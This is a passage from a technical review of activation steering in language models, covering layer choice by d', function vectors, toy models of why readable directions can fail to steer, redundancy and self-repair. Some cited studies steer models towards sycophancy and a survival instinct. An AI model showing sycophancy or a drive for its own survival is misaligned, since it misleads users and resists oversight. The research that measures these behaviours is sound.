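*Sweep Less, Steer More* tests $d'$ as a way to choose the layer. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B towards five behaviours: sycophancy, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, hallucination, and corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to its goals). They compared a full sweep of layers 10 to 31, which takes 110 runs, with two shorter searches. One steers only at the layer with the highest $d'$, which takes 5 runs. The other tries the three layers with the highest $d'$ and uses the validation set to choose among them, which takes 15.

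The median of 83% given earlier is for the single top layer on multiple-choice questions. The best of the top three layers recovered a median of 97% of the full sweep's improvement. Results varied widely across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. The top layer did as well as the full sweep in 5 of them. For hallucination in Llama, steering at the top layer raised the score from 36% to 48%, whereas the full sweep reached 80%. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the top layer lowered the score from 86% to 82%. Each test set had only 50 questions, so that four-point drop is a difference of two answers.

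In open-ended answers, the success of $d'$ depended on how the researchers built the steering vector.

| Activations used for the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

(Median share of the full sweep's improvement.)

For vectors built from the end of the response, choosing only the top layer often worked poorly. In Gemma, steering at that layer left the hallucination score at .24, the same as without steering, while another layer reached .74. Even at their best layers, these vectors tended to steer less well. Testing three layers would be better when using the last token of the response, but the chosen layer still fell far short for three behaviours in Qwen.

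The study doesn't compare choosing a layer by $d'$ with choosing one at random or by probe accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the 83% is due to $d'$. If most layers between 10 and 31 steer fairly well, a random choice would also recover a large share. Choosing layers by AUROC recovered comparable shares in Sadeghi and Becker's sweeps, but on different tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which predictor is better.

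Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues also report in *Predictable Steering* that $d'$ identifies the best layer for the same kind of multiple-choice behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Both papers also use the steering direction to check individual answers. After steering, the researchers projected the activation of the model's answer onto the line and noted which side of the midpoint it fell on. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, this check nearly always identified whether the multiple-choice answer showed the target behaviour when that behaviour was immediate rewards, corrigibility or hallucination, where the highest $d'$ was about 5 to 10. The check was close to useless for survival instinct and sycophancy, where $d'$ peaked at 1.7 to 2.5.

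The choice of layer followed a different pattern. For survival instinct and sycophancy, the top layer recovered at least 75% of the possible improvement in five of six cases. For hallucination, it recovered 27 to 63%, the weakest results of any behaviour apart from the one reversal in Llama. A good choice of layer therefore depends on whether $d'$ rises and falls with the steering effect from layer to layer, rather than on how high $d'$ is.

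### What d′ adds to probe accuracy

Like probe accuracy, $d'$ measures how easily one can read a concept from activations. It has two advantages for comparing layers.

The class separation $d'$ keeps rising after probe accuracy has reached its ceiling. If the projected values in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, the best cut-off classifies a share $\Phi(d'/2)$ of them correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 69% for a $d'$ of 1, 93% for 3, 99.4% for 5 and practically 100% for 10. On 300 pairs of training examples, going from 5 to 10 would correct only about four classifications, although the classes are twice as far apart relative to their spread. $d'$ would therefore rank one such layer well above the other, even though their probe accuracies are nearly the same.

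$d'$ also describes the vector that researchers will add, the difference of means, which separated the classes less well than the best probe direction in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. At a layer where the difference of means separates the classes poorly, a probe can still classify them very well, but $d'$ will be low. A low $d'$ can also be a sign that the average difference is a noisy estimate, as with the attention heads in inference-time intervention.

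Neither advantage shows what later layers do with the vector. The value of $d'$ at layer 20 would be the same even if the change had no effect on what later layers compute. The researchers avoided part of this problem by searching only layers 10 to 31, which leaves out about the last quarter of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers.

Other researchers have proposed measurements that depend less on how far apart the classes lie. *TopoSteer* (2026) scores a layer by the shape of its cloud of activation differences, a kind of connectivity that it contrasts with discriminability. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how strongly a written instruction changes the activations at each layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and character trait, an earlier study had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large change or the one just after it. Accepting either layer makes a match easier, and matching an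 earlier choice does not show that steering there has a larger effect.

### Function vectors

Function vectors seem to contradict the idea that steering works best where a concept is readable. A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any worked examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed each vector as the average activation after prompts with correct examples minus the average after prompts without any. The study covers 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

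Nadaf expected some tasks to be readable but impossible to steer. To find them, Nadaf ran the logit lens on prompts without examples. A task counted as readable if, at some layer, the right token ranked among the top ten for more than 10% of prompts. It counted as steerable if its function vectors produced more than 10% correct answers.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
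| Logit lens doesn't read it | 10 | 1 |

(Each of the 72 cases is one task in one model.)

The expected pattern appeared in only three cases. In ten others, the vector worked even though the lens could not read the answer at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf reports 88% accuracy from a vector added at layer 4, though a separate table gives an average of 66.5% over prompt templates. The lens placed the right capital among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of the prompts at any layer.

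Better methods of reading the answer closed some of these gaps. A tuned lens closed one of the 14 gaps counted in another of the paper's tables. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, and none of the methods could read it in the other five. Hewitt and Liang's control, which trains the same probe on random labels, ruled out several false successes. For object colours, the probes ranked the right colour in their top ten for 82 to 88% of prompts, but the control did at least as well because there are few colours to choose from.

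Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. At layer 32, the last in Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens essentially gives the model's own prediction of the next token. If the steered model usually named the right capital immediately, the lens should rank that capital highly there. But even after steering, the right capital reached the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts. This is probably because the lens result counts as correct only if the answer's first token comes next, while steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens. An answer that began with "the city of" could pass only the second test. Accepting the answer anywhere in a short output is even more lenient when the task is to name a word's first letter, as it is in three of the ten cases.

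The result on depth doesn't depend on this comparison. Function vectors often worked best at an early layer. For capitals, the best layer averaged 6.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5.2 in its instruction-tuned version. When the logit lens could read answers at all, it could first do so at layers 22 to 36. The layers differed even when both methods succeeded. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best steering layer averaged 13.8, but the lens could first read the answers at layer 24. Choosing the layer by logit lens, as Billa recommends, would probably have been a mistake for these tasks.

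### Answers, operations and behaviours

Billa and Nadaf used vectors for different purposes. Billa's vectors raise the probability of one fixed word, such as "November", whatever the prompt. A function vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't work by favoring a single answer. When Nadaf passed the function vectors through the output matrix, the top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy. By Billa's argument, such a vector should have no useful effect. But it works because later layers turn it into a different answer for each prompt, and Billa's approximation leaves those layers out.

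| Study | What the vector should do | How the study reads the concept | How it scores steering | Where steering works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Produce one fixed word | Logit lens | Probability of that word | Last quarter of the model |
| *Sweep Less, Steer More* | Strengthen a behaviour | $d'$ | Multiple-choice accuracy or a judge's score | Varies; only layers 10 to 31 tested |
| Nadaf | Carry out a task | Logit lens and other readers | Right answer within a few tokens | Often the early layers |

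The way a study scores steering also favours some layers over others. A vector added just before the output can raise the probability of one word without affecting anything else the model does. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid directions of this kind. Billa's best layers in Gemma-2-2B, 22 to 24 of 26, are all in that last fifth. They are suitable for producing a particular next word but may not be for changing how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

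Direction agreement can also be measured either within one vector or between vectors. Braun and colleagues measured how well the examples that make up one vector agree, and found that this predicts steering success. Nadaf compared vectors for the same task built from differently worded prompts. After accounting for the task, their similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well a vector worked on the other wording. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from different types of prompt steered about equally well, even with cosine similarities as low as .07. A vector's consistency with its own training examples is therefore a better guide to whether it will work than its similarity to another working vector.

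Function vectors would be a demanding test for $d'$, because $d'$ doesn't depend on the output matrix. Researchers could compute $d'$ at each layer from the same prompts with and without examples. If it peaked around layer 5 for capitals, they could use it to find a layer that the logit lens misses. But $d'$ might stay high at every later layer, since a prompt with fifteen worked examples is easy to tell apart from one with none.

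## Why a readable site can be a poor place to intervene

An invented residual stream with only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, is enough to separate reading a concept from steering it. Let the concept $c$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. At the start,

$$a = c + \varepsilon, \qquad b = 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. A later block copies $a$ into $b$ and adds fresh noise $\eta$:

$$b \leftarrow b + a + \eta$$

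The output depends only on the final value of $b$. Suppose both kinds of noise are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

Before the block, $b$ is 0 regardless of the concept, so a probe on $b$ can do no better than chance. Adding $\delta$ to $b$ still moves the output by $\delta$, because the block adds its contribution to $b$.

After the block, both numbers carry the concept. But $b$ is just a noisier copy of $a$ and adds no information once $a$ is known. The Fisher discriminant therefore puts all its weight on $a$:

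$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Steering along this direction changes only $a$, which nothing uses any more, so the output stays the same. The difference of means weights $a$ and $b$ equally, so a step of size $\delta$ along it raises both $b$ and the output by $\delta/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71\delta$.

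| Direction | Accuracy reading along it | Output change from adding $\delta$ | Concept in the output after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, before the block | 84% | $\delta$ | Gone |
| $b$, before the block | 50% | $\delta$ | Unchanged |
| $a$, after the block (best probe) | 84% | 0 | Unchanged |
| Difference of means, after the block | 81% | $0.71\delta$ | Gone |
| $b$, after the block | 76% | $\delta$ | Gone |

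After the block, ranking the directions by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by effect.

Readability is therefore neither necessary ($b$ before the block) nor sufficient ($a$ after the block) for influence. *MoRFI* (2026) reports both mismatches in a language model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many learned features, to compare two fine-tuned versions of the model. Ranking the features by how much their average activation differed between the versions was a poor guide to which ones to steer. Most of the top-ranked features that the paper's method had rejected did not improve accuracy when steered, and five of the twelve features in its main results were missing from the top of the ranking.

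The example also shows that steering can fail because of the direction rather than the site. After the block, steering with the difference of means works, and steering with $b$ alone works even better. The probe's vector has no effect there, so someone who tried only that vector might wrongly conclude that the layer comes too late.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder can put weight on sources with no relevant signal, simply to cancel correlated noise. The usual remedy, described in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, is to multiply the classifier's weights $w$ by the covariance of its inputs, $\Sigma_X$. In the two-number model after the block,

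$$\Sigma_X\, w = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 2 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 2\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the difference of means. The same holds for the best linear probe between any two classes. This may be why the difference of means usually steers better than a probe's vector, as Li and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker found. Their experiments establish the advantage by intervention, but not that correlated noise causes it.

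### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a vector tests whether a direction is sufficient to change the output. To test whether it is necessary, researchers remove the activation's component along a unit vector $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

The two tests can give different results. Before the block, adding to $b$ works fully by activating a route that the model wasn't using, but removing $b$ changes nothing because it was already 0. After the block, the probe's direction fails both tests despite having the highest accuracy.

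Arditi and colleagues used both tests to choose refusal directions. The tests disagree on Liu's overthinking direction, but in the opposite way from $b$. Removing the direction lowered accuracy, while adding it with either sign did not reliably improve accuracy.

Even a successful intervention can combine two directions that are useless separately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction disconnected if it differs between prompts but can't affect the output, and dormant if it can affect the output but doesn't differ between prompts. They studied activation patching along a single direction $v$, which gives prompt B the value that prompt A has along $v$:

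$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + \big(\langle h_A, v\rangle - \langle h_B, v\rangle\big)\, v$$

Suppose someone deletes the copying block from the two-number model. Without noise, the activations are (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Patching $a$ doesn't change the output, and neither does patching $b$, which is 0 for both prompts. But patching along the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, turns B's activation into (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, so the concept appears to affect the output along the diagonal, even though the model never uses $a$.

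Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in a real model's MLP blocks. In one task, the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. An optimised direction in one block seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. The inner activation of an MLP block usually has several times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so the block's second matrix maps many of its directions to zero.

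Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, the kind ROME makes. An edit could therefore activate a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain how a strong edit might override what other layers supply, but nobody has shown that it explains the edits Hase and colleagues made. Not all such directions are illusory. In the same names task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of whether the model uses it.

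### Redundant copies

The same information can be present in several places because the residual stream keeps what each layer writes. If an output averaged $n$ equally good copies, a probe would do equally well on each, but adding $\delta$ to one would move the output by only $\delta/n$.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested parallel routes by intervention. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They shifted the activation at the written bit towards the opposite value without changing the visible token. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank.

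Probes could read the next bit with more than 96% accuracy under both sets of rules, but the information took different routes. Under the first set, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the second, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting four connections together removed about 69%. An intervention on one connection would therefore work well in the first case and poorly in the second, and probe accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

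*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found a similar effect in models that judge statements true or false. One or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In models with two such neurons, weakly disturbing both affected later components by more than the sum of the effects of disturbing each alone. Ahmad and colleagues explain that disturbing only one neuron leaves the other still carrying part of the signal.

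A second experiment by Shih and colleagues is consistent with redundancy but doesn't test it directly. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They also made a second version of each prompt, with the answers shuffled among the examples. They then copied the last token's activation at a single layer from the correct prompt into the shuffled one.

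| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, same size as the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full strength | 54% | 82% |

(Values are shares of the gain from copying the correct activation at that layer and all later ones.)

The 100% reference comes from copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt at every later layer. This only reproduces the correct prompt's answer, because the last token's activation after the final layer determines the next word.

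Copying at one layer probably fails because the shuffled examples are still in the prompt, where later attention heads can read them again. Shih and colleagues do not rule out other explanations, such as a state that later layers construct. The full-strength vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A vector can therefore steer well without recreating the activation the model would normally have at that site.

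### Later layers undoing a change

Later components can also counteract a change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most probable next token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text, and found incomplete, noisy compensation across many later layers. Both studies disabled components, so they don't show that models also reverse an added vector.

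*Stories in Space* is the most direct evidence on steering. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the emotions in a story after each sentence and steered it towards higher ratings. When they steered with the probe's weights, probes at later layers showed that the effect faded if they steered one layer but lasted if they steered a range of layers. The paper attributes the difference to self-repair.

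However, steering one layer with the difference of means worked, so the choice of vector must be part of the explanation. Later layers might cancel the probe's vector but not the difference of means, or the probe's vector might never have affected what those layers compute.

The fading doesn't settle whether later layers actively correct the change, because each later layer has its own probe. An added vector stays in the stream until some layer writes its opposite, but a later probe may read the concept from another direction and fail to detect it. Measuring the later activations along the original vector would show whether it was still there. The same doubt applies to the speech recogniser in which a shift from male to female voices faded by the last layer. Steering several layers adds a separate vector from each layer, so its success doesn't show that later layers had been undoing a single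 addition. The interventions establish that the measured effect fades in one model with one kind of vector, which is consistent with active correction but doesn't demonstrate it.

The effects of changing a single layer don't always fade in later layers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports an intervention at layer 16 that still clearly affected activations at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. The best steering strength was also similar at all these layers. But the intervention had a limited effect on the next token's activations, so the paper recommends repeating it throughout generation.

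Ahmad and colleagues dispute that self-repair is a response to damage at all. They varied the signal in the neurons that carry the true-or-false verdict and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct answer:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the signal has its normal value. At 0 it is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3. The component then contributes −2 at $\lambda = 1$, +1 at $\lambda = 0$ and +4 at $\lambda = -1$. These contributions all lie on the same straight line, even though the increase can look like the component has started compensating for the changed signal.

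Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these and positive for 16. Ahmad and colleagues call those with a negative slope counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. The researchers selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. They tested only true-or-false verdicts in these models, but seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern in the names task.

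If counterweights respond to steering in the same way, they would cancel a fixed share of moderate steering. Stronger steering would then still have an effect, whereas a mechanism that restored the original state would keep cancelling it. But the relationship was linear only between −1 and 1, and it flattened below −1. It may not apply to the function vectors that Shih and colleagues used, which were far larger than natural changes.

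*MoRFI* suggests instead that later layers may turn many imprecise changes into similar outputs. Its best interventions raised accuracy even though they pushed features well beyond their levels in the model version the interventions were meant to restore. The paper didn't test what the later layers did.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Quite different vectors can steer a model equally well, as Braun and colleagues found for vectors built from different types of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable and that a successful vector therefore can't reveal which direction represents a concept. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores $o$ is approximately linear:

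$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The Jacobian $J$ shows how much each output score changes with each number in the activation. Its null space is the set of vectors $v_0$ for which $Jv_0 = 0$. Adding such a vector to a steering vector $v$ doesn't change the effect of $v$. After the block in the two-number model, $J = (0\;\;1)$, so (0, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 1) all steer equally well. The probe's direction, (1, 0), is in the null space, so steering along it has no effect.

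Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions: that the later layers respond smoothly, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the concept, and that at least some changes at the layer affect the output. Because $J$ differs between prompts, their proof also needs a null space that works for every prompt, which doesn't follow from these assumptions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from 200 prompts by finding the directions in which activations hardly vary. But a direction with little variation can still have a large effect on the output. Before the block, $b$ doesn't vary at all, yet changing it moves the output by the full amount. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of $J$.

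They tested the prediction by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed a classifier's ratings by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which they count an effect as negligible. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar ratings, even for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54). But the ratings would also be similar if neither vector had much effect at the strength used.

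A comparison of the raw output scores gives weaker support. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the scores moved when they added a perpendicular vector $v_\perp$ to $v$. They divided this by the distance between the scores for $v$ and those for a random vector of the same length:

$$R = \frac{\lVert o(v) - o(v + v_\perp)\rVert}{\lVert o(v) - o(v_{\text{rand}})\rVert}$$

The ratio $R$ was between 0.47 and 0.73, which the paper treats as confirmation because it is below 1. However, if $v_\perp$ were in the null space, $R$ would be close to 0. A model that responded equally to every direction, and so had no null space, would give about 0.71, because $v$ and a random vector of the same length are about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as $v$ and $v + v_\perp$. A lower ratio can arise because $v$ moves the scores more than a random vector does. The perpendicular vectors evidently changed the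 output in ways that the trait classifiers mostly missed.

Shih and colleagues provide stronger evidence that different changes can produce the same behaviour. In the state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for directly editing the hidden bit. The two changes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit.

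How well other vectors can replace the intended one depends on the model. In the test with worked examples, a function vector for a different task and two other structured vectors, scaled to the same length as the intended vector, recovered 61 to 67% of the reference gain in Qwen. The intended vector recovered 54%, and a random one recovered 18%. In Llama, the intended vector recovered 82%, and no alternative recovered more than 9%. Interventions have therefore confirmed that different vectors can have similar effects, but they have not confirmed that a large null space is the reason.

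### When readability and influence should coincide

The direction with the most influence at a site is the one in which the output changes fastest. Researchers find it by tracing the direction that matters at the output back through the later layers. Before the block in the two-number model, the output equals $a + b$ plus noise, so this direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A step of size $\delta$ along it moves the output by $1.41\delta$, more than changing either number alone by $\delta$. A probe would never find this direction, because $b$ is always 0.

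*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots, carrying a probe's direction back through the part of the model that produces actions. The ordinary probe direction doesn't account for how that part responds to an intervention. The resulting direction matches the ordinary one only if the later computation depends on the same combination of numbers that the probe reads.

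Formal results on whether probing and steering directions agree mostly concern the last layer. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), one influential formal account of concepts as directions applies only to the activation just before the output matrix. This account defines one direction from output words, which corresponds to probing, and another from contexts, which corresponds to steering, and connects the two through a specially chosen inner product (*From Weights to Activations*, 2026). *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a concept's representation matched when the two directions are the same.

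*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows why adding a probe's vector $\beta$ to a last-layer activation can be a poor way to intervene. The probe uses $\beta$ to measure activations, and using the same vector to change them is justified only if straight-line distance reflects how much the output changes. The paper's method instead adds $\beta$ to $\phi(h) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid h]$, the average of the output-word vectors weighted by the probability the model gives each word, and then finds the activation that produces this new average. The paper proves that, among all activations with the same probe reading, this one changes the output probabilities least, as measured by KL divergence.

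A small change in $h$ shifts $\phi$ by the covariance of the output-word vectors times that change. The two methods agree when this covariance only rescales $\beta$. When they disagree, adding $\beta$ still makes the concept more probable, but it has side effects on other words. That increase in probability follows from Park and colleagues' assumption that the probe correctly gives the concept's probability for every activation. The probe after the block in the two-number model breaks that assumption, since it still reads $a$ when only $b$ affects the output.

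In the middle layers, a probe's vector should also be a good steering vector under four conditions:

- The later layers use the direction the probe reads, not just another copy of the information.
- Noise within each class doesn't tilt the probe away from the difference of means. This holds exactly when $\Sigma_W\Delta\mu$ is a multiple of $\Delta\mu$, for example when the noise is equal and independent in every direction.
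- No other copy or opposing component cancels most of the change.
- The push is small enough for later layers to respond roughly in proportion.

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy also requires that the conditions hold about equally well at every layer, or that accuracy rises and falls with whatever limits steering. Otherwise, the most accurate probe may be at a layer after which the model no longer uses the concept, which is the proposed timing explanation for late-layer failures. Alignment with the output matrix can't establish these conditions either when later layers process the change further.

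Probing and steering sometimes work best at the same layers. The survey of the linear representation hypothesis cites several studies in which both worked best in the middle layers. In one, which tested six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in a 28-layer model, both worked best at the 15th layer. This doesn't show that the model used the direction the probe read. The hidden-bit experiment is more informative because Shih and colleagues knew how each move should change the state. When they kept the edited bit fixed and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match.
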